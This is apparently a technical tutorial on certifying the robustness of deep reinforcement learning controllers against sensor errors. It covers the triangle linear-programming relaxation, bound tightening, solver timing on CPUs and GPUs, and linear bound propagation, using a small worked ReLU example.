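# Linear programming bounds and other ways to certify the robustness of deep reinforcement learning controllers

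## What a robustness certificate for a neural controller states

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network. Researchers have trained such networks to manipulate objects, steer robots through crowds of pedestrians, and play video games.

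A neural controller acts on sensor readings, which always contain some error. The controller often still acts well, but sometimes a small error makes it choose a much worse action, and anyone who can tamper with the readings can search for such an error. Testing can't check every case, because the error range contains infinitely many possible readings. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers all of them. What is guaranteed varies considerably between methods, even among certificates that use the word "robust".

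### The controller and the error around its readings

A policy is the function that maps an observation to an action. If the actions form a continuous range, such as a motor torque, the policy network usually outputs the action itself. If there is a short menu of actions, a common choice is a Q-network, which outputs one number per action, the Q-value; the policy then takes the action with the highest one. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the Q-value as

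$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a\right],$$

the expected sum of the future rewards $r_t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody can compute this exactly for an interesting system, so in practice "Q-value" means the network's estimate of it.

Each neuron in the network adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The result is its pre-activation, $z$. The neuron then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive (the neuron is on) and zero otherwise (the neuron is off).

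The certificate also needs a perturbation set: all the states considered possible given the observed one. Usually this is a box around the observation $\hat s$,

$$B(\hat s)=\{\,s : |s_i-\hat s_i|\le \varepsilon_i \ \text{for every input } i\,\}.$$

Each input has its own half-width $\varepsilon_i$. Work on image classifiers could use a single $\varepsilon$ because all pixels share one scale. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a robot's inputs mix positions, velocities and joint torques, and that an error of 0.1 metres can't be compared with an error of 0.1 metres per second. A single $\varepsilon$ large enough for the least accurate sensor would greatly overstate the error of the most accurate one. In their pedestrian simulation, only the other agent's measured position has a non-zero $\varepsilon$.

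Papers differ on where they centre the box. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, centre it on the true state and ask what the policy would do with each false reading in the box. The true state evolves as usual, and only the controller's view of it is wrong. Everett and colleagues centre the box on the reading and ask what the policy would do in each state that might be the true one. A running controller has only the reading, so it needs the box centred there. If the half-widths are fixed, both versions pair the same states with the same readings. If the sensor gets worse with distance, they no longer do, and the box around the reading has to cover every state that could have produced it.

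Gaussian noise has no finite limit, so Everett and colleagues suggest setting each half-width to two standard deviations, for 95% confidence. That 95% applies to each input separately, so with ten independent inputs, all ten stay inside the box only about 63% of the time.

### The exact worst case in a small example

For one action, the exact worst case is the smallest Q-value anywhere in the perturbation set:

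$$Q_L(\hat s,a)=\min_{s\in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a).$$

Take a controller with a single input $x$, observed at 0 with $\varepsilon=1$, so that the true value may lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$. It has two actions. Action 1 has $Q(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, and action 2 has the constant Q-value −0.3. Working out action 1 by cases gives:

| True value of $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | $Q(x)$ for action 1 |
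|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | $x$ (on) | 0 (off) | $x$ |
| 0.5 to 1 | $x$ (on) | $x-0.5$ (on) | 0.5 |

The fourth combination, first neuron off and second on, is impossible because $x$ would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. So the exact minimum is 0. Action 1 beats action 2 by at least 0.3 whatever the true value is.

Both neurons needed a case split because each can be on or off within the box. A neuron's pre-activation bounds, $l$ and $u$, are the limits on its pre-activation over the perturbation set. Here they are −1 and 1 for the first neuron, and −1.5 and 0.5 for the second. A neuron whose bounds straddle zero is called unstable. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.25, the second neuron's bounds would be −0.75 and −0.25, so it would be off throughout the box and only the first neuron would need a case split.

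### Why the exact answer is expensive

The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from four with two neurons to $2^n$ with $n$. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

The problem is easy to solve for any one combination of on and off neurons, so the difficulty is in finding the right combination. Once every neuron is fixed on or off, the network is a linear function and the problem becomes a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers can do this in polynomial time. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a network with only identity activations needs no case split.

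Complexity theory makes this precise with a yes-or-no question: does any state in the box have a Q-value at or below some number $c$? Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that questions of this kind are NP-complete, repairing flaws in the earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. Membership in NP means that a "yes" can be confirmed quickly given the right hint, which here is the on/off pattern.

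For the other half, hardness, they turned 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Give each of the $n$ variables an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let a network with one hidden layer compute

$$y=\sum_{i}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(\text{sum of the clause's three terms})\big),$$

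where a term is $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1-x_i$ for a negated one. Two ReLUs make each absolute value. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second subtracts 1 for every clause left false. The largest possible output is therefore $n/2$ if the formula has a solution and less if it has none. Flip the sign and this is a worst-case minimum over a box, with every reading at ½ and every $\varepsilon_i$ equal to ½. A fast method for exact worst cases would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

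That construction needs one input per variable, but the problem remains hard, at least in theory, for controllers with few sensors. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it stays NP-complete for a single input in [0, 1] and layers only four neurons wide, provided the network may be deep. Even approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Stable neurons need no guess, so in practice the difficulty depends on the number of unstable ones, which tends to fall as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Katz and colleagues likewise found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

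A certificate establishes that no bad state exists, and Bournez and colleagues classify the problem of deciding whether this is true as coNP-complete. One bad state is enough to prove a controller fragile, and anyone can check it, but a proof that none exists may have to be enormous unless NP and coNP are equal, which few expect.

"NP-complete" does not mean "needs exponential time", though people often read it that way. That reading became harder to defend in October 2026, when Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI also refuted it. The refutation undercuts one of the two results in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) on approximating the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision, because that result assumed the hypothesis.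 The other result is unaffected, since it assumes only that P differs from NP.

None of this speeds up a verifier today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### Sound, complete, verified, certified

Because the exact minimum is impractical to compute for many networks, most methods compute a certified bound instead, a number proved to lie below (or above) the network's output everywhere in the perturbation set. In the example, the crudest method bounds each neuron separately. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least 0 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is at most 0.5, so action 1's Q-value is at least −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether action 1 ranks above action 2, whose Q-value is −0.3. It is loose because the calculation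 pairs a low output from the first neuron with a high output from the second, and no single $x$ produces both.

The method behind that number is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, but incomplete, meaning that it may leave some cases unsettled however long it runs. The case-by-case calculation was both sound and complete. Linear programming, in the form most of this field uses, relaxes each unstable neuron to a small convex region. It is also sound but incomplete, and it gives tighter bounds than bounding neurons one at a time.

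The meanings of "verified" and "certified" are less settled. Lütjens and colleagues used "verification" for exact methods and "certification" for faster, relaxed ones. A year later, Everett and colleagues (the same three people) called a network verified robust at an input if no allowed perturbation changes its decision. They defined a certificate as any piece of information that bounds how good a solution is. Readers can therefore learn little from the label on a certificate and need to read the inequality it proves.

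### Five claims a certificate can make

| Claim | What holds for every allowed error | What the proof needs besides the network and the box |
|---|---|---|
| The action does not change | The same action has the highest Q-value | Nothing |
| A Q-value stays above a number | $Q(s,a)\ge c$ | Nothing, but $c$ concerns the network's estimate |
| The control input stays in a range | $u_{\min}\le\pi(s)\le u_{\max}$, with $\pi$ the policy | Nothing |
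| The closed loop stays safe | No unsafe state occurs up to time $T$ | A model of the controlled system |
| The total reward stays above a number | Reward over a whole run is at least $c$ | A model of the system, or many trial runs |

For the first claim, Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between each rival action's Q-value and the chosen action's. If no difference can rise above zero, the choice does not change. This method can certify a choice even when the separate bounds on the Q-values overlap. Suppose action 2 in the example always had a Q-value 0.1 below action 1's. The controller would always choose action 1, but separate bounds could not show this because the two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and −0.1 to 0.4, overlap.

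A network can pass this test and still choose a bad action, such as steering into a wall for every reading in the box. For that reason, Katz and colleagues went further in their work on ACAS Xu. They proved that small perturbations leave the advisory unchanged for certain inputs, and also that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away and never does when it is close and on a collision course. These additional properties still concern the chosen action, but their input regions are based on which advisory is safe rather than on sensor error.

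The second claim is more informative about quality, subject to the caveat in the table. If the network's estimate is off by up to $\alpha$, the guaranteed value drops by $\alpha$, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that training does not reliably produce a known $\alpha$. The minimum Q-value over the box also covers only one bad reading, because a Q-value estimates future reward on the assumption that later readings are clean. Repeated bad readings can do far more damage. In a three-state toy problem built by Zhang and colleagues, a policy that is optimal with clean readings collects no reward once an adversary can falsify every reading, while a policy that acts at random still collects some.

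Continuous controls need the third claim, a provable limit on how much the output can shift, because a torque will nearly always shift slightly when the controller's inputs do. Whether a shift of that size is harmless depends on the machine being controlled, so one cannot determine it from the network's weights alone.

The fourth and fifth claims cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and its system together. Safety proofs for the loop usually compute reachable sets, which are all the states it can occupy at each time. Total reward is even harder to certify. If every step of a run has an unchanged-action certificate, the reward for that run is guaranteed too. Zhang and colleagues found such runs in some settings of the Atari game Pong, though the guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested. If some steps lack the certificate, the analysis must follow every action the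 controller might take at them. With $n$ such steps and $m$ possible actions at each, there are $m^n$ trajectories (the paper prints $n^m$, evidently a slip). Twenty such steps with three possible actions each give about 3.5 billion trajectories.

*CROP* (2021) certifies both per-state actions and total reward, and also calls total reward the harder of the two to certify. It works with smoothed policies, which average the network's behaviour over random noise, and its guarantees are statistical. More recently, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a lower bound on an exponential utility of the total reward, which accounts for risk as well as average performance.

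### Why a controller needs more than a flag

Much of the mathematics here comes from image classification, where a certificate typically classes a result as robust, not robust, or unsure. A classifier's operator can set a doubtful image aside, but a controller must still act at the next time step. Everett and colleagues observe that the classification literature mostly leaves open what to do when the answer is anything other than robust.

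If action 2 in the example instead has a constant Q-value of 0.2, it looks better than action 1 at the observed $x=0$ (0.2 against 0), but action 1 is better at $x=1$ (0.5 against 0.2). The flag only marks the decision as not robust. A controller can still choose between the actions by comparing their worst-case values, which are 0 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2. Unlike the flag, these values also show how serious a wrong action could be, which may range from a short delay to a crash.

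Feedback also complicates certification. A wrong turn of the wheel changes where the car is and therefore what its sensors report next, whereas a misread image produces one wrong label and doesn't affect the next image. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes how any slack in the bound on one output widens the set of states to consider at the next step. A wider set makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the next bound, and the process repeats at each step. Treating all the steps exactly avoids the slack but brings back the search over on/off patterns, since a network applied $T$ times is in effect one network $T$ times as deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses this unrolling to prove NP-completeness for networks four neurons wide.

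## Writing and solving the linear program

A linear program avoids the search over on/off patterns by replacing each unstable neuron's two linear rules with a small triangle that contains both. A controller has to solve many such programs for each decision.

### From network to program

Number the hidden layers 1 to $K$ and write $h^{(0)}$ for the input $s$. The program has a variable for every input, every pre-activation $z$ and every neuron's output $h$. It has four kinds of constraint:

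1. Each input stays in the box, $\hat s_i-\varepsilon_i\le s_i\le \hat s_i+\varepsilon_i$.
2. Each layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs plus constants, $z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$.
3. A stable neuron keeps its exact rule, which is $h=z$ if $l\ge 0$ and $h=0$ if $u\le 0$.
4. An unstable neuron gets three inequalities:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

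The linear program minimises the Q-value of one action, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To certify that the chosen action does not change, the program minimises its Q-value minus that of another action, and is solved once for each alternative. A continuous control input needs both a minimum and a maximum.

On a graph of $h$ against $z$, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, known as the triangle relaxation. Two of its sides are the ReLU itself, and the third joins the ReLU's end points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that no smaller convex region contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. The triangle overstates the output most at $z=0$, where the neuron outputs zero but the triangle allows anything up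 to $-ul/(u-l)$. The full LP bound is the optimum of the program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron.

Ehlers (2017) introduced the triangle constraints in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, adding them to an exact search to rule out many on/off patterns at a time. One test used 500 questions about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical until Ehlers gave them the constraints. Gurobi was then slightly faster in most cases than Planet, Ehlers's purpose-built tool. Much of the benefit therefore came from the relaxation itself, which many papers still call the Planet relaxation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) derives it from the exact program by letting each neuron's on/off variable take any value between 0 and 1.

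### Why the minimum is a certified bound

Pick any state in the box, run the network on it, and write down every $z$ and $h$. These numbers satisfy the box constraints and the equalities automatically. They satisfy $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$ because $h$ is the larger of 0 and $z$. For the third inequality there are two cases:

- If $z$ is between $l$ and 0, then $h=0$, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because $z\ge l$.
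- If $z$ is between 0 and $u$, then $h=z$, and the right-hand side exceeds it by

$$\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}-z=\frac{(-l)(u-z)}{u-l}\ \ge 0 .$$

Every real run of the network is therefore a feasible point of the program. The program minimises over all the real runs and some impossible ones too, so its minimum cannot be higher than the worst real Q-value:

$$Q_{LP}(\hat s,a)\le Q_L(\hat s,a).$$

The linear program's minimum is a guaranteed bound only if $l$ and $u$ are true limits on $z$, because limits that are too narrow can exclude real runs. Limits that are wider than necessary keep the bound valid but make it looser, because they enlarge the triangle.

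### The program for the running example

Action 1 in the running example has $Q(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The first neuron has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, and the second has $l=-1.5$ and $u=0.5$. Putting these into the third inequality gives

$$h_1\le 0.5\,(x+1),\qquad h_2\le 0.25\,(x+1).$$

The program minimises $h_1-h_2$. For any fixed $x$, the lowest value comes from making $h_1$ as small as possible, which is $\max(0,x)$, and $h_2$ as large as possible, which is $0.25(x+1)$. What remains is a function of $x$ alone,

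$$\max(0,x)-0.25\,(x+1),$$

which equals 0 at $x=-1$, −0.25 at $x=0$ and 0.5 at $x=1$. It is made of two straight pieces that meet at $x=0$, so the minimum is −0.25, with $h_1=0$ and $h_2=0.25$. The real network never produces this point. At $x=0$ the second neuron's pre-activation is −0.5, so its output is zero.

Even so, the bound is above action 2's constant −0.3, so action 1 is better by at least 0.05 whatever the true $x$ is. The crude bound of −0.5 could not show this because it does not account for both neurons sharing the same $x$.

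The exact minimum is 0, so a gap of 0.25 remains. Each triangle is the smallest convex region for its own neuron, but the two triangles together still allow pairs of outputs that no single $x$ produces and that are not a weighted average of the pairs from several values of $x$.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

For the first hidden layer, $l$ and $u$ have an exact formula. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs, and its extremes over the box come from moving every input to one end or the other:

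$$l_j,\,u_j=\sum_i W_{ji}\hat s_i+b_j\ \mp\ \sum_i |W_{ji}|\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The same calculation, known as interval arithmetic, also works for deeper layers, using ranges of neuron outputs instead of input ranges. It is no longer exact there, for the same reason that the bound of −0.5 was loose.

Suppose the two neurons of the running example feed a third one with pre-activation $z_3=h_1-h_2+0.3$. The table compares three ways to find its limits.

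| Method | Lower limit of $z_3$ | Upper limit of $z_3$ | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.2 | 1.3 | Unstable |
| Linear program | 0.05 | 1.05 | Stable, always on |
| Exact | 0.3 | 0.8 | Stable, always on |

We can use the exact rule $h_3=z_3$ for the third neuron because its limits come from the linear program. Limits from interval arithmetic would require a triangle for this neuron too, which would add more slack.

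The tightest version of the full LP bound therefore solves two extra programs for each hidden neuron, one minimising its pre-activation and one maximising it, a technique known in optimisation as optimisation-based bound tightening. The programs for one layer contain triangles for all earlier layers, which require those layers' limits, so the layers must be processed in order from input to output. Programs within a layer do not depend on each other, so Salman and colleagues could spread theirs over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

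Ehlers repeated the procedure several times and added the property under test as a further constraint. For a controller, that would mean assuming that the Q-value is at most $c$ and finding limits that are guaranteed only for states where this is true. If the constraints contradict each other, no such state exists. Adding the property lets information flow backwards from the output, so a second pass can improve on the first. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) argues that backward information is much weaker than forward information, and recommends processing layers in forward order even when both are available.

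One could also compute each $l$ and $u$ exactly by searching over on/off patterns for every neuron. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), this quickly takes more time than it saves later.

### How many programs one decision needs

In their pedestrian simulation, Everett and colleagues used a Q-network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 11 actions, each a different change of heading. The first layer needs no linear programs because a formula gives its exact bounds. The second layer needs 128, two for each neuron, to find the lower and upper bounds. Each action needs one more to find a lower bound on its Q-value, which brings the total to 139 linear programs per decision.

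The time available for that depends on how often the controller acts. Ten decisions a second is plausible for choosing a heading, fifty for balancing a pole on a cart, and a thousand for setting motor torques.

| Decisions per second | Time for one decision | Time per program, if 139 run in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 0.72 ms |
| 50 | 20 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.007 ms |

The network also has to run within this time. Everett and colleagues measured 0.30 ms for a plain decision with this network on a desktop processor. A decision took 1.85 ms on average with Fast-Lin, whose linear bounds need less computation and no solver.

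These programs are small because only two inputs, the other agent's position coordinates, are uncertain. For a second-layer neuron, each first-layer output can be set to whichever side of its triangle gives the lowest value, as in the running example. That leaves a convex function of the two coordinates to minimise. The 11 programs for the actions are larger because they include the second layer's triangles and its 4,096 weights.

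A controller can also skip some of the 139 programs. If interval arithmetic already shows that a second-layer neuron is stable, the neuron keeps its exact rule and needs no tighter limits. The controller can reduce the work much further by computing all the hidden limits with a fast method and solving only the last set of programs exactly, which Salman and colleagues call LP-LAST. This takes 11 programs per decision here, which leaves 1.8 ms for each program at fifty decisions a second.

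*Fit-LRP* (2026) uses a related division of labour, taking the intermediate bounds from existing methods and optimising only the final linear bound exactly, on a CPU. The paper reports that, on some of the hardest safety problems for cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control), this was faster than leading exact verifiers running on GPUs.

### Simplex and interior-point solvers

The feasible points of a linear program form a region with flat sides, and if there is an optimum, at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method moves from one corner to a neighbouring one in steps called pivots. In the worst case the number of pivots grows exponentially, but Ehlers notes that in practice simplex is often faster than methods guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

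The main advantage of the simplex method here is that it can warm start, or begin from the solution of a similar problem. The 128 programs for the second layer have identical constraints and differ only in what they minimise, so the best corner for one neuron is a feasible starting corner for the next. Warm starting is less convenient after a new sensor reading, which moves the box and so changes $l$, $u$ and the slopes of the triangles.

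An interior-point method instead moves through the inside of the region. It usually needs a few dozen iterations, but each one requires solving a large system of linear equations. An earlier solution is also little help as a starting point, because it lies on the edge of the region and the method needs to start well inside. The method is therefore better suited to one large program than to 139 small ones.

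A controller with a deadline may have to stop its solver early. The value reached by then is a valid lower bound only if the solver approaches the minimum from below. The ordinary (primal) simplex method approaches it from above, because it moves through feasible points, whose values are all at or above the minimum. In the running example, the corner $x=1$, $h_1=1$, $h_2=0.5$ has the value 0.5, which is not a valid lower bound because the true minimum is 0.

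The dual simplex method approaches the minimum from below, so its value is a valid bound at any stage. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) tested these early bounds by giving Gurobi's dual simplex a time limit. The bounds became much worse without a comparable saving in time, because each iteration is slow.

### Dual methods built for networks

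Bunel and colleagues designed a solver that can stop at any point. It cuts the network between layers and gives each side of a cut its own copy of the pre-activations. Call the copy that the earlier layer computes $z_A$, and the copy that enters the ReLUs $z_B$. The linear program requires the two to be equal. The new method drops this requirement and adds a charge for disagreement, with a price $\rho$ for each neuron:

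$$q(\rho)=\min\Big[\,Q+\sum_k \rho_k^{\top}\big(z_{B,k}-z_{A,k}\big)\Big].$$

In a real run of the network, the copies agree and the multiplier term is zero, so $q(\rho)$ never exceeds the true minimum for any multipliers $\rho$. The best multipliers give exactly the full LP bound.

With the pieces separated, each one is easy to minimise. The input piece is a linear function over a box, so each input goes to one end. For a neuron, it is enough to check the three corners of its triangle. In the running example this gives

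$$q=\min_{x}\big[-\rho_1x-\rho_2(x-0.5)\big]+\min_{\text{triangle 1}}\big[\rho_1z_1+h_1\big]+\min_{\text{triangle 2}}\big[\rho_2z_2-h_2\big].$$

| $\rho_1$ | $\rho_2$ | Input part | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 | −0.4375 | −0.375 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

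Setting all the dual variables to zero gives the same crude bound as treating each neuron separately. The values in the third row give the optimum of the linear program. Values that overshoot the optimal ones, as in the last row, give a looser bound that is still valid.

The solver uses the difference between the two copies to improve the Lagrange multipliers step by step. Each step uses the same matrix operations as running the network forwards and backwards, so ordinary deep learning software can perform it. Bunel and colleagues could solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU.

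They then used the bounds inside an exact verifier for image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem. On the deepest of three networks, the verifier with Gurobi took 3,007 seconds on average and ran out of time on 54% of problems. With the better of the two new solvers, it took 385 seconds on average and ran out of time on 6.8%. The comparison was on unequal hardware, with Gurobi on one CPU and the new solvers on a GPU, but the ability to use a GPU is a large part of the new solvers' advantage.

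*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) extends this approach. Its Active Set solver starts from the dual of the triangle program and adds a few variables at a time, each of which brings in part of a tighter relaxation. A controller with time left over could use such a method to get a tighter bound than the full LP gives.

### First-order solvers on GPUs

General-purpose solvers now run on GPUs too. The best known is PDLP (primal-dual linear programming), a first-order method, meaning that it uses only gradients. It keeps a trial solution and a set of penalties for violating the constraints, and updates them in turn with small gradient steps. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) explains that this suits GPUs because nearly all the work is multiplying a matrix by a vector, an operation that simplex and interior-point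 methods cannot rely on as heavily.

Later versions are considerably faster. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that *cuPDLPx* runs about 7 to 11.5 times as fast as an earlier GPU version on two standard collections of problems. *H-PDLP* (2026) is competitive with the CPU and GPU solvers it was tested against, and lags mainly when stricter accuracy is required. The two collections consist largely of big industrial problems, so the speed-ups may not carry over to a small controller.

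*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant timings, from tightening variable bounds in 20 neural network verification problems. Each problem had between about 970 and 1,930 variables and needed two linear programs per variable, or about 3,000 programs on average. Gurobi's dual simplex, solving them one after another, took an average of 379.7 seconds per problem. The paper's batched method took 14.8 seconds on an Nvidia B200 GPU. Dividing by the number of programs gives roughly 126 ms per program for Gurobi and 5 ms for the batched method.

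The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage. Blin and colleagues point out that 26 processor cores would match the GPU if they shared the work perfectly. The GPU method also reached its limit of 100,000 iterations on every problem and left some programs unsolved. Most of the programs made no difference, since after Gurobi's standard simplifications they tightened the bounds of only 59 to 168 variables per problem.

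A GPU has less of an advantage on small programs because each operation has a fixed start-up time. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) found that this overhead matters less as problems grow. Solving many programs together spreads the overhead across them. *PaNGEA* (2026) does this by placing related programs side by side in one matrix, as Blin and colleagues do. In a timing test by Blin and colleagues, multiplying a matrix by 512 columns took no longer than multiplying it by 32. All 128 second-layer programs would fit in such a batch, but the 11 for the actions depend on the second-layer results and must be solved afterward.

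In a separate experiment closer in scale to the controller, Blin and colleagues solved 154 linear programs, each with 1,399 variables, in 0.03 seconds using warm-started simplex on eight processor threads. This was the experiment's smallest case and the only one in which the GPU gave no substantial speed-up. At the same rate, 139 programs would take about 27 ms, which is fast enough for ten decisions a second but not for fifty. This estimate is rough because the controller's programs are smaller, while each of the 154 had an unusually good warm start, differing from an already solved program by a single variable bound.

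If PDLP stops early, its dual values may slightly violate the conditions that make a bound valid, so they need care before use in a certificate. Blin and colleagues check those conditions to within $10^{-8}$, widen every computed bound by a small margin, and ignore improvements below $10^{-4}$. In network programs, every variable has finite limits, so one can also repair the dual values directly by setting any with the wrong sign to zero, then compute the bound they imply, much as in the table of prices above. Apart from rounding error, this bound is valid however early the solver stopped.

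### How the cost grows with width, depth and ε

A network with $K$ hidden layers of $w$ neurons each and $m$ actions needs up to $2w(K-1)+m$ linear programs. For the pedestrian network, this maximum is 139. It rises to 267 if the width of both layers is doubled, or to 395 if the depth is doubled to four layers of 64 neurons.

The programs also get larger from layer to layer, because each one includes the weights and triangles of all earlier layers. Under the optimistic assumption that solving time grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the program, the total time for deep networks would grow roughly as $w^3K^2$. Doubling the width would then multiply the time by about eight, and doubling the depth would multiply it by about four.

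The experiments by Bunel and colleagues illustrate this growth. The verifier with Gurobi spent about 1.2 seconds per sub-problem on the base network, 4.6 on a wider one and 10 on a deeper one, calculated by dividing the average time by the average number of sub-problems. The full procedure takes a great deal of computation at the scale of image classifiers, where the experiments by Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years.

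ε has a less direct effect, through the number of unstable neurons. If the box is small enough that every neuron is stable, the network is linear inside it, so the formula used for the first layer gives the exact worst case without a solver. If 20 of the 64 second-layer neurons are unstable, they require 40 programs and the actions require 11, for a total of 51.

Once every neuron is unstable, the programs stop growing, but the bound keeps getting looser as the box grows. Doubling a neuron's $l$ and $u$ doubles the largest error its triangle allows, $-ul/(u-l)$. That error widens the limits for the next layer, which makes that layer's triangles larger too.

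## Faster linear bounds and the limit they share with the linear program

A controller with one millisecond per decision cannot solve 139 linear programs in that time, but it can multiply some matrices. Several methods compute certified bounds using only matrix products. These bounds are usually looser than the full LP bound. With tuning they can match it, but by a 2019 theorem they cannot be tighter.

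### Interval bounds

The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which the verification literature calls interval bound propagation. It applies the formula for the first layer's limits to every layer, using the previous layer's output ranges in place of the sensor errors. This takes two matrix-vector products per layer, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths, so it needs about twice as much computation as running the network.

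Interval bounds give the same −0.5 as before for action 1 of the running example, because they are computed for each neuron separately, without using the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Precision is lost this way at every layer, so the bounds for a deep network can become too wide to be useful. Everett places interval bounds at the fast, conservative extreme of the trade-off between computing time and conservatism.

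### Two lines for each unstable neuron

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the input. It confines each unstable neuron's output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ h\ \le\ s\,(z-l),\qquad s=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The upper line is the sloping third side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU. Stable neurons keep their exact rule.

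Straight lines can be substituted into one another. The calculation starts at the output and works back, holding at every stage a lower bound of the form $\lambda^{\top}h+d$. At the start, $\lambda$ contains the output weights of one action, or the difference between two actions' weights, and $d$ the matching constant. Then, for each hidden layer from the last to the first:

1. Replace each unstable neuron's output with a line. Where $\lambda_j\ge 0$, use the lower line, so the coefficient on $z_j$ becomes $\mu_j=\alpha_j\lambda_j$. Where $\lambda_j<0$, use the upper line, so that $\mu_j=s_j\lambda_j$, and add $-\lambda_j s_j l_j$ to $d$. For stable neurons, $\mu_j$ is $\lambda_j$ if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
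2. Replace the pre-activations with their weighted sums. The new coefficients are $\lambda^{(k-1)}=W^{(k)\top}\mu^{(k)}$, and $d$ grows by $\mu^{(k)\top}b^{(k)}$.

At the input this leaves a linear function, $Q(s,a)\ge g^{\top}s+d$, with $g=\lambda^{(0)}$. Its minimum over the box needs no solver, because each input simply moves to whichever end lowers the sum:

$$\min_{s\in B(\hat s)}\big(g^{\top}s+d\big)=g^{\top}\hat s-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|g_i|+d .$$

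*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Both work backwards through the network and have similar running times.

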